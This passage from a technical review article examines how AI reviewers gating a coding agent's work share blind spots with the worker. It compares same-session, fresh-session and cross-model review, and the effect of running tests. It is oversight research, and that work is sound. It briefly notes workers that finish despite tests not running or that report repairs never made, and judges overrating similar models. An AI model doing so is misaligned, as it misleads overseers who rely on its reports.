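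Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that such a combination can in theory do better than independent versions. In the example, a reviewer with the opposite weakness, missing ordinary faults with chance 0.95 and the others with chance 0.20, would let through on average 9.75 of the 30 faults left by the more blind-spot-prone worker. These models describe programs that do the same job, not a worker and its reviewer, but the formula holds for any two chances that vary from fault to fault.

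### What repeated reviews leave behind

If the same model reviews the work twice, each fault has the same chance of escaping each review. The covariance in the formula then becomes the variance of r, which can't be negative, so repeated reviews by one model can never beat independent ones on average. The table shows how many faulty tasks remain for the earlier worker that leaves 15 faults of each kind, assuming it perfectly repairs whatever a review finds.

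| Reviews | Ordinary faults left | Blind-spot faults left | Total | Total if misses were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| One | 3.0 | 14.25 | 17.25 | 17.25 |
| Two by the same model | 0.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 9.9 |
| Three by the same model | 0.1 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| One each by two different models | 1.7 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

In the last row, the added model has a 0.575 chance of missing each fault. Alone, it would let through 17.25 faults on average, the same as the original reviewer. Adding it helps because its misses don't follow the original reviewer's pattern. Real models are unlikely to differ this neatly, so 9.9 illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

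After three reviews by the same model, 99% of the remaining faults are in its blind spot. A clean record is therefore little evidence that the work is free of such faults. Before any review, 15% of the tasks contain a blind-spot fault. Assuming no false alarms, 15.5% of the tasks that pass all three reviews contain one. The share rises slightly because the reviews have removed tasks with ordinary faults from the group. The share of tasks with ordinary faults falls from 15% to about 0.1%, so three clean reviews are strong evidence that the work contains no ordinary faults.

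A small experiment suggests that reviews can divide this sharply. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one bug in each of five short Python functions and had four AI reviewers examine each function five times. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function, the reviewer caught the bug in all five reviews or in none. But the bugs broke obscure industry rules that Zietsman picked to test this idea, so faults in everyday code probably divide less cleanly. The Cornell and Alibaba experiment with repeated reviews also fits the pattern, since its third and fourth rounds added only half a percentage point.

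### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a well-known test of whether programs written independently also fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes it, 27 students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more.

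*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the programs were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It adds that minor differences in how the teams worked would probably not have prevented many of these shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

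Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly decides that they don't fit. The mistake often remained when the language or the agent changed. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed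 on exactly the same inputs. However, none of the Codex programs failed.

Running three programs and taking the majority answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competitive-programming problems. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, the researchers compared which of the remaining tests each pair of solutions failed. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. Some of this overlap exists because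 certain tests are harder, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

Solutions that failed different tests often had the same fault. In a problem about which values on a grid are connected, 34 partly correct programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were.

When Nogueira and colleagues took majority votes among three solutions from one model, the vote achieved only 27% of the improvement that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently. With solutions from at least two models, it achieved 44%. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A gate that sends one model several differently worded review prompts may therefore gain less variety than its designer expects. However, they tested writing code, not reviewing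 it.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

The largest studies use multiple-choice questions, for which researchers already have answers from hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

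Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

They also showed how this affects a model that grades others without an answer key. If the judge and the model it grades would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, and in some cases greatly overestimated models from their own company. A reviewer without tests or a specification has much the same problem.

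Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

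A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

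Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, and the overlap was greatest between pairs of weak models. They suggest that stronger models avoid simple mistakes that many weaker ones make. Both results may be right, because Kim and Goel count models that settle on the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues count programs that fail the same test, possibly with different wrong outputs. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, so it is unclear whether the strongest coding models' faults are becoming more alike.

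*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent multiple-choice study, found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A gate that blocks only when a majority of reviewers object would often ignore a correct objection from just one of them. Blocking on any objection would avoid this, but the gate would also block on every reviewer's false alarms.

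### What multiple choice leaves out

These percentages don't translate into a miss rate for code review. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while code can go wrong in far more ways. Whoever wrote the question may also have made one wrong answer tempting, and two models can both choose it without having much else in common. Kim and colleagues' figure of 33% assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive, so part of the gap between 33% and 60% comes from how the questions were written.

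The multiple-choice format also introduces its own errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare in the benchmark. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, searched for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions needed the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the biggest pattern among 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

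The larger difference is that a reviewer checks an existing answer, which can be easier than producing one. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a formal proof tool confirmed security vulnerabilities in 89 programs written by language models. The researchers then asked each model to review its own programs for security problems, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. So a model can sometimes find a fault in code it wrote itself. However, the prompt told the models what kind of problem to look for, and a general review might find fewer. The count also doesn't show how often the models would have called safe code vulnerable.

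Reviewers can also run code, and they can miss a fault by not mentioning it, whereas a multiple-choice test always requires an answer. The studies are good evidence that models share mistakes, but they can't measure the covariance between one worker's faults and one reviewer's misses. To measure that, researchers need faults the worker made and repeated reviews of each one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* comes closer, using planted errors in software, documentation and scripts. It reports that findings overlapped by 52.2% within one model and 37–46% across models.

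### Common training and the same reading of a request

Similar training is the most obvious cause of a shared blind spot. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the leaderboard with 349 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. These estimates don't separate the effects of training data and training methods. Goel and colleagues found a stronger rise in similarity among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that methods matter too.

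Zietsman's experiment suggests that a reviewer can miss a bug because it doesn't know the relevant rule. One function calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and the planted bug swapped the times for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the bug in every run, but Claude, Codex and Amazon Q always missed it. Claude stated the swapped times as the official rules in all five of its reviews. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed that in every run. Missing training data is a plausible explanation, but Zietsman inferred it from the reviews and didn't inspect the data.

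Using models from different companies doesn't remove every shared weakness. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had raised 1,912 concerns about instruction files for coding agents. The best AI reviewer raised only 2.2% of the human concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all, and none of the three raised any of the 38 concerns about invented content. They did somewhat better on questions they could check, such as whether a command works. These figures measure overlap with human reviewers, so they don't count valid problems that only the AI reviewers raised.

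An ambiguous request can lead the worker and the reviewer to the same wrong interpretation, even if their training differs. Ron and colleagues give an example from the missile specification, which doesn't make clear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. Either angle gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rounding rule makes the answers differ when the comparison is very close. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity accounts for much less than that suggests, because their example involves programs by only one Gemini model, and the widespread failure was the mistake about circles.

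The evidence supports this cause directly when models write programs, but only indirectly when they review them. Some models in *BOBA* accepted code built on false assumptions. This shows that reviewers often fail to question an interpretation, but not that they would have reached it themselves. If a request is ambiguous, a different model may choose another reading and raise a useful objection.

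### What the worker passes to the reviewer

The UT Austin slides warned that the worker's explanation can anchor the reviewer, which produces a shared blind spot that doesn't come from their training. *When Does a Second Model Help?* mentions an earlier pilot in which a worker's output went through a verifier and a director. When the later stages could see earlier conclusions, they only confirmed them. This is a short remark about the same researcher's unreviewed work, so it is weak evidence by itself. The Cornell and Alibaba experiment is much stronger evidence, and it found no consistent harm from showing the reviewer the worker's full record.

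Comments in the code can have the same effect, as in the Selenium case from CRBugBench, and a fresh context doesn't remove them. In a related experiment by Zietsman, the descriptions inside the functions helped the reviewer instead. They originally stated the correct industry rule, and the reviewer found faults by comparing the code with them. Zietsman had to replace them with neutral wording to test what the reviewer could find without help. A reviewer that relies on such text may also accept code that matches a wrong description.

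The worker's tests can share its assumptions and make them look more convincing. In the regex-log task, most of the worker's tests shared its wrong assumption about the order of address and date, so a reviewer that only ran them would have seen 39 passes. This is direct evidence of how the failure happens, but it comes from one case.

Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models mostly targeted mistakes that models make and missed mistakes typical of people. Even if that helps them check another model's code, they can still leave out whatever the worker overlooked. In his own experiments, tests based on the correct rules caught every planted bug, including those that all the reviewers missed. These tests had an unfair advantage because the person who planted the bugs knew where they were. Still, such tests bring in information that both models may lack, which a second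 opinion on the code alone can't do.

### Familiar text and stated authorship

A reviewer might also be more lenient towards text that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own output, and tested whether the effect extends to similar models. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

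This doesn't show that the judges favored the style of the answers, because the measure of similarity is based on shared mistakes, and a judge that would give the same wrong answer will accept it however it is worded. An experiment on style would have to change only the writing, for example by having another model rewrite a faulty function without changing what it does. A preference for familiar text may also cause reviewers to miss faults in code, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for shared knowledge.

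The effect of stated authorship can be tested separately, because a label can change while the text stays the same. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, did this with scientific papers. Two models reviewed 165 conference submissions with the authors' institutions hidden, replaced by famous ones, or replaced by invented, modest-sounding ones. Alharbi had inserted 145 errors across 55 of the papers. The stated institution had no significant effect on how many errors the models found, and their average scores barely changed. One model's averages were 7.43 with no institution, 7.44 with a famous one and 7.38 with a modest one.

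The prompt's instructions mattered much more. Adding one sentence that told the models to cross-check claims raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. With the ordinary prompt, the two models, which came from different companies, both missed every error that reversed a trend, such as saying that accuracy falls when a table shows it rising.

Alharbi varied the names of human institutions but did not test labels such as "written by you" or "written by another model", which could have a different effect. A developer can test whether such labels matter in a gate by submitting the same faulty changes under each label and comparing how many faults the reviewer reports.

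## Reviewers compared: same session, fresh session and different model

Developers setting up a gate can try to avoid shared blind spots through their choice of reviewer. The worker can review its own work in the same conversation, the same model can review it in a fresh session, or another company's model can review it. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a preprint by Tae-Eun Song, compares these options in 900 review sessions on the same faulty work. For the October 2026 version, Song audited the records, excluded some of them and dropped some earlier figures.

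### How the experiment worked

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Every piece received one wrong fact, one internal contradiction, one thing that fails in a real environment, one omission and one error of a type labelled RCVR. (Song's text explains RCVR as "recoverability gaps", but the matching question in the reviewers' prompt is about what a reader could misunderstand.)

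There were ten kinds of review, each run three times on every piece. Claude did four. In two of these, it reviewed the piece either once or twice in the conversation that had produced it. In the other two, it started in a fresh session with either the piece alone or, as a subagent, the piece and the user's original request. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did the other six, each reviewing with and without the request.

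A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. It gave three points if the line number agreed, up to four for shared keywords and one for the same error type, and it accepted a match at two points. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

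If a reviewer lists six findings for a piece and two of them match the five planted errors, its precision is 2/6 (33%), its recall is 2/5 (40%) and its F1 is 36%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything or by reporting only one safe finding. Reporting a real fault that wasn't planted counts as a false alarm here, so the scores understate every reviewer's precision.

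### One review at a time

The table gives averages over the 856 sessions that remained after the audit. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Reviewer | Given the request? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
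| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh subagent | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

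The best outside reviewer scored 3.7 points more than Claude in a fresh session. The difference is not statistically significant, but a test on 30 pieces can easily miss a real difference of this size.

Only Claude's second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse. The prompt for that pass told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. If Claude therefore left out faults it had already reported, the instruction explains some of the low score.

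A single review in the same conversation came within 1.5 points of the fresh session. The fresh session was ahead in the first run, 37.2% to 25.7%, but behind in the second, 25.0% to 28.6%. Song excluded the third run of self-reviews, so there is no third comparison. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not be what the model wrote.

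Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision, but it found only 20.0% of the planted errors when it had the request. In a gate, high precision doesn't make up for missing so many errors, because the turn ends whenever the reviewer finds nothing. The gap between Flash and GPT-5.4 (8.3 points) is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and the fresh Claude session. A team that replaces a strong reviewer from the worker's own model family with a weak one from another family may well get worse reviews.

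Outside reviewers also raise false alarms because they lack knowledge that the worker has. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of these reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to this, and in 136 of the 187 the reviewer had claimed that some feature or tool doesn't exist. A gate that blocked only on findings the outside reviewers labelled major or critical would have kept 70.0% of their correct findings, but also 54.7% of their false ones.

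### Two reviews and their overlap

The case for using a different model is stronger when its review is added to one by the first model. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points). Each total is the highest Song got from any combination of runs for that type of pair, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

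However, the single GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. So GPT-5.4 may have raised the total because it was the better reviewer, whether or not it tended to miss different errors than Claude. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews tests this. On the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that is not significant (the interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3).

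The two reviews in the mixed pair found 35 of the same errors. Song divides this by the 85 errors that at least one review found, which gives an overlap of 41.2%. Neither review found the other 65 errors. If the two had missed errors independently, they would both have missed about 54 (calculated from Song's counts). The covariance term in the previous section implies such an excess when some faults are hard for both reviewers.

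Averaged over all runs, the errors found by two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2%, those found by Claude and GPT-5.4 by 46.1%, and those found by Claude and Flash by 36.5%. Fresh Claude reviews overlapped with Claude's reviews in the original conversation by 59.9%. Starting a new session therefore hardly changed which errors Claude found, while overlap was lower between different models. Song treats this as descriptive, because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds. For example, Flash found about three-quarters as many errors as Claude, so their overlap could not exceed about 74%.

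Adding a review by a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%, a difference of two errors.

### Code, documents and seldom-found faults

On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Claude's precision was higher (46.9% against 35.6%), but GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors. On the tutorials, all six kinds of outside review scored higher than any of Claude's four. The outside reviews scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, and Claude's scored no more than 24.5%.

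Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its structure better, and that a different model has different expectations of a document. Neither explanation has been tested, and each category has only ten pieces. The request lowered GPT-5.4's score on the presentation scripts from 25.8% to 15.4%, but raised its score on code. Swings that large suggest that much of the difference between categories could be noise. For a coding gate, the result is at least a reason not to assume that a different model will review code better than the one that wrote it.

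The reviewers differed less in which types of error they missed most often. The table shows the share of each type of planted error that the reviewers found. The three outside models were given the request.

| Type of error | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
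| Fails in a real environment | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| RCVR | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Omission | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to find an omission it has to work out what should be there. None of the four reviewers found more than about a fifth of the omissions, and the strongest model did hardly better than the rest, so changing the reviewer does little to help catch them. Omissions are also common in real work, as a later experiment in this section shows.

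### Why this does not isolate the change of model

When Song replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, several other things changed too. GPT-5.4 may be a more capable reviewer. It ran inside Codex, Claude ran inside Claude Code, and the Gemini models received the prompt through a plain API, so each had different system instructions and possibly different tools. Codex could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer key, but it may still have had access to one.

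The scoring could also be biased. The matcher accepts a finding on the right line even if it describes a different problem, and nobody checked the matcher's decisions by hand. Its keywords come from Korean descriptions of the errors, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English in the first run, so the matcher may have given Claude too little credit.

The Claude results are the least certain. They come from Song's earlier studies, and Claude Code transcribed them into files without keeping the model's raw output. Song calls the remaining ones unverified. The work is a single-author preprint, and neither it nor the studies it builds on have been peer reviewed.

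The experiment also can't directly measure a shared blind spot, because the errors were planted rather than made by Claude while trying to do the job properly.

Song also ran the comparison on public data from an older benchmark, with answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that had written the answers (interval −1.2 to 2.2). The reviews were yes-or-no judgments by models from early 2024, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

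### What a fresh context can do

*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can usefully check itself from a new conversation. In it, language models steer a simulated robot through houses in search of objects such as a particular dresser. When the agent asks to stop, a separate session of the same model judges whether the robot has reached its goal. The judge receives the goal, the map, a record of steps and up to twelve images, including four of the area around the stopping place. It doesn't see the agent's conversation or the agent's opinion of the outcome. If the verdict contradicts the agent's claim, the harness returns the evidence to the agent and then accepts its next request to stop. It does this only once per task.

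With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, the robot succeeded on 81.5% of 2,669 tasks. Without the check before stopping it succeeded on 76.1%, and the 95% interval for the loss is 3.1 to 7.8 points. So the errors of worker and judge can't have coincided completely, even though both were the same model. (Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that separate sessions don't make the errors independent.)

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the fresh conversation, because the judge also had new evidence. When the judge received one image of the stopping place instead of four, success fell by 2.9 points. That is more than half of the drop from removing the check before stopping altogether. The agent might have corrected itself if it had seen the same four images. A fresh context is still easy to get, but a gate should also give the new session evidence beyond the worker's result.

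### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the pairing that many users of stop hooks have in mind. The models, running in Claude Code and Codex, each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything, and it returned the final program itself. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

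| Worker | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts repaired | Passing drafts broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

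GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts added 15 solved problems, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the gain did not require a second model. Both gains are significant after correction for multiple tests, and so is the loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts.

On Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5, the outside reviewer, repaired the same number of failures as Claude did. Ten failures are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that GPT-5.5 caught problems that Claude missed. The reviewers did differ in the damage they did to working code. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. In cases they read by hand, Xiang and colleagues noticed that Claude tended to repair one detail while GPT-5.5 tended to rewrite, though they didn't count how often.

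The result may only reflect which model was stronger on these problems, rather than which model reviewed which. The weaker the worker, the more errors a reviewer can fix and the less correct work it can break. Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two effects, and the difference between the two mixed orders (89.7% against 82.8%) is not significant. In Xu and Chen's much smaller pilot, Codex was the reviewer with more material findings. Either order could plausibly do better on other tasks, so a team would do better to test its own pair of models than to adopt either ranking.

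The danger is also smaller for a stop gate than the experiment suggests. The experiment's reviewers had to output a whole program, so any needless rewrite went straight into the result. A gate returns findings, which the worker can reject. Some of the gains also had little to do with finding bugs. In one repair, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program.

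One way to get variety without adding a second model is to give the same model several roles. In a small case study in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, three models from different families each audited two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. On average, findings overlapped by 22.8% when one model played two roles and by 15.2% when two models played the same role. Both figures are low, so roles may help too, but nobody checked whether the findings were real faults, and invented faults would also lower the overlap.

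There is little direct evidence on the effect of model family. Kim and colleagues found related errors among models from the same company, but their finding was on multiple-choice questions. In the Cornell and Alibaba experiment, the difference by family went in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

### Withholding the worker's account

To avoid anchoring a fresh reviewer, a gate can also keep back the worker's final message and transcript.

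*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied what reviewers saw while keeping the reviewers the same. It mainly uses 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten open-source Python projects. 101 of the attempts failed the projects' official tests, which neither worker nor reviewer saw, and 76 of those failed attempts left out required behaviour. Six smaller or older models had to accept each attempt, reject it or say they were uncertain.

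None of the six reviewers did best when given the full record of the worker's session. With that record, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 17% of the omissions. Giving reviewers the patch without any account of the work did not solve the problem either. Llama 3.1 8B, shown only the patch, accepted every patch on the nine omissions in the set that Guo and colleagues used for design.

The worker's account can even help the reviewer. In a test with 24 deliberately created omissions, the worker's own reports revealed 19. A gate that withholds the final message also withholds these admissions. The Cornell and Alibaba experiment found that the account had no consistent effect in either direction. A reasonable compromise is to pass on what the worker ran and what it says is unfinished, but leave out its arguments for why the solution is right.

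Song also tests a different change with a similar name, information restriction, which withholds the user's request from the reviewer. Without the request, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews without findings. These gains are too uncertain to justify hiding the request from a gate's reviewer.

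### Running the code

One of the attempts in Guo and colleagues' collection shows what reading can miss. The issue asked Django, a web framework, to reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. The worker added this check:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch looks right and includes a new test, but it still lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The worker had tried to run its test, but no test ran, and it finished anyway. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the patch in all five votes when it saw only the diff, and rejected it in all five when given the result of the official test.

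To see whether such results help in general, Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers organised notes that nobody had checked, for instance that a patch modifies test files or may not cover a requirement. They then replaced the notes with the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 attempts, 90 wrong and 32 right, that they had kept out of the design.

| Reviewer | Wrong attempts caught, unchecked notes | Right attempts rejected, unchecked notes | Wrong attempts caught, test results | Right attempts rejected, test results |
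| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Among reviewers given unchecked notes, those that caught more bad work also rejected more good work, and a larger model was not reliably better. Five of the six caught more bad work and rejected less good work when they had test results. The two that made no mistakes are OpenAI models, like the worker, so coming from the same company did no visible harm when the evidence was decisive.

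These figures are an upper limit and partly circular, because the official tests define which attempts are right and a reviewer only has to repeat their results. Qwen 2.5 72B often failed to do so. In 173 of 198 wrong rejections that Guo and colleagues examined, it reported passing tests as failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. Where a test gives a clear answer, a script should read the result, and the model should judge only what the tests don't settle.

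A real gate doesn't have the official tests. Guo and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, and kept it only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. Their system accepted the patch if the test passed on the new code and rejected it otherwise. Patches with no usable test went to Llama 3.1 8B, unless a static check had already found an error the patch caused.

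The results were much worse. On 121 attempts, the system caught 76% of the wrong ones but also rejected 66% of the right ones. Llama, which had to decide without a conclusive check, made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The rates were similar (80% and 67%) on 59 attempts where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the patches and the tests. This is weak evidence that shared blind spots did little harm, since the two sets contain different attempts.

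Rejections were correct 82% of the time when a test still failed on the new code, but acceptances were correct only 30% of the time when the test passed. Guo and colleagues consider the failure strong evidence and the pass weak. Even this may overstate the evidence, because about 70% of the attempts that changed any code were wrong and 30% right to begin with, so a passing test added practically nothing. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts, as is the estimate that the 82% and 30% rates rest on only about 20 patches. Some tests covered only part of the required behaviour, while others checked for more than the issue required, and even the project's own solution failed them.

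A reviewer that has tools may not use them. When GPT-4.1 could read, search and execute code, it issued fewer than one command per attempt on average and reached a decision on only about half of the attempts. The reviewer in the Cornell and Alibaba experiment was explicitly told to prove each requirement by running the program, which may be one reason that design worked better.

### The four measures side by side

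| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | loyalty to conclusions in the worker's conversation | everything the model doesn't know | weak by itself: no significant gain in *When Does a Second Model Help?*; a clear gain in *NavHarness*, where the judge also had new evidence |
| Another model | gaps and habits peculiar to one model | faults that are hard for both, such as omissions | moderate that findings differ, weak that the difference itself helps, because the reviewer's strength varies too |
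| Withholding the worker's account | anchoring on the worker's explanation | wrong comments and tests in the code itself | mixed, with a loss of information about skipped work |
| Running the code | false impressions of what the program does | behaviour that no test covers, and wrong ideas of what the user wants | strong if reliable tests exist, poor for a single generated test |

The measures are hard to judge separately because most gates apply several at once. A Stop hook that calls Codex to check Claude's work changes the model, starts a new context, usually leaves out most of the conversation and may run the tests. Any of these could explain an improvement. To find out which one matters, a team can save a set of changes with known faults and repeat the review, altering one thing each time. It can start with the test results, because a script can supply those without the cost of a second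 model.

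## What happens after a block: repairs, false alarms and cost

A block gives the worker a description of what to repair and a chance to repair it, but the gate can't control what the worker does next. The worker may fix the fault, dispute the finding, make a needless change, break something that worked, or report a repair it never made. The evidence comes from several experiments that each measured one or two of these outcomes, and none of them tested a Stop hook.

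### From a correct finding to a repair

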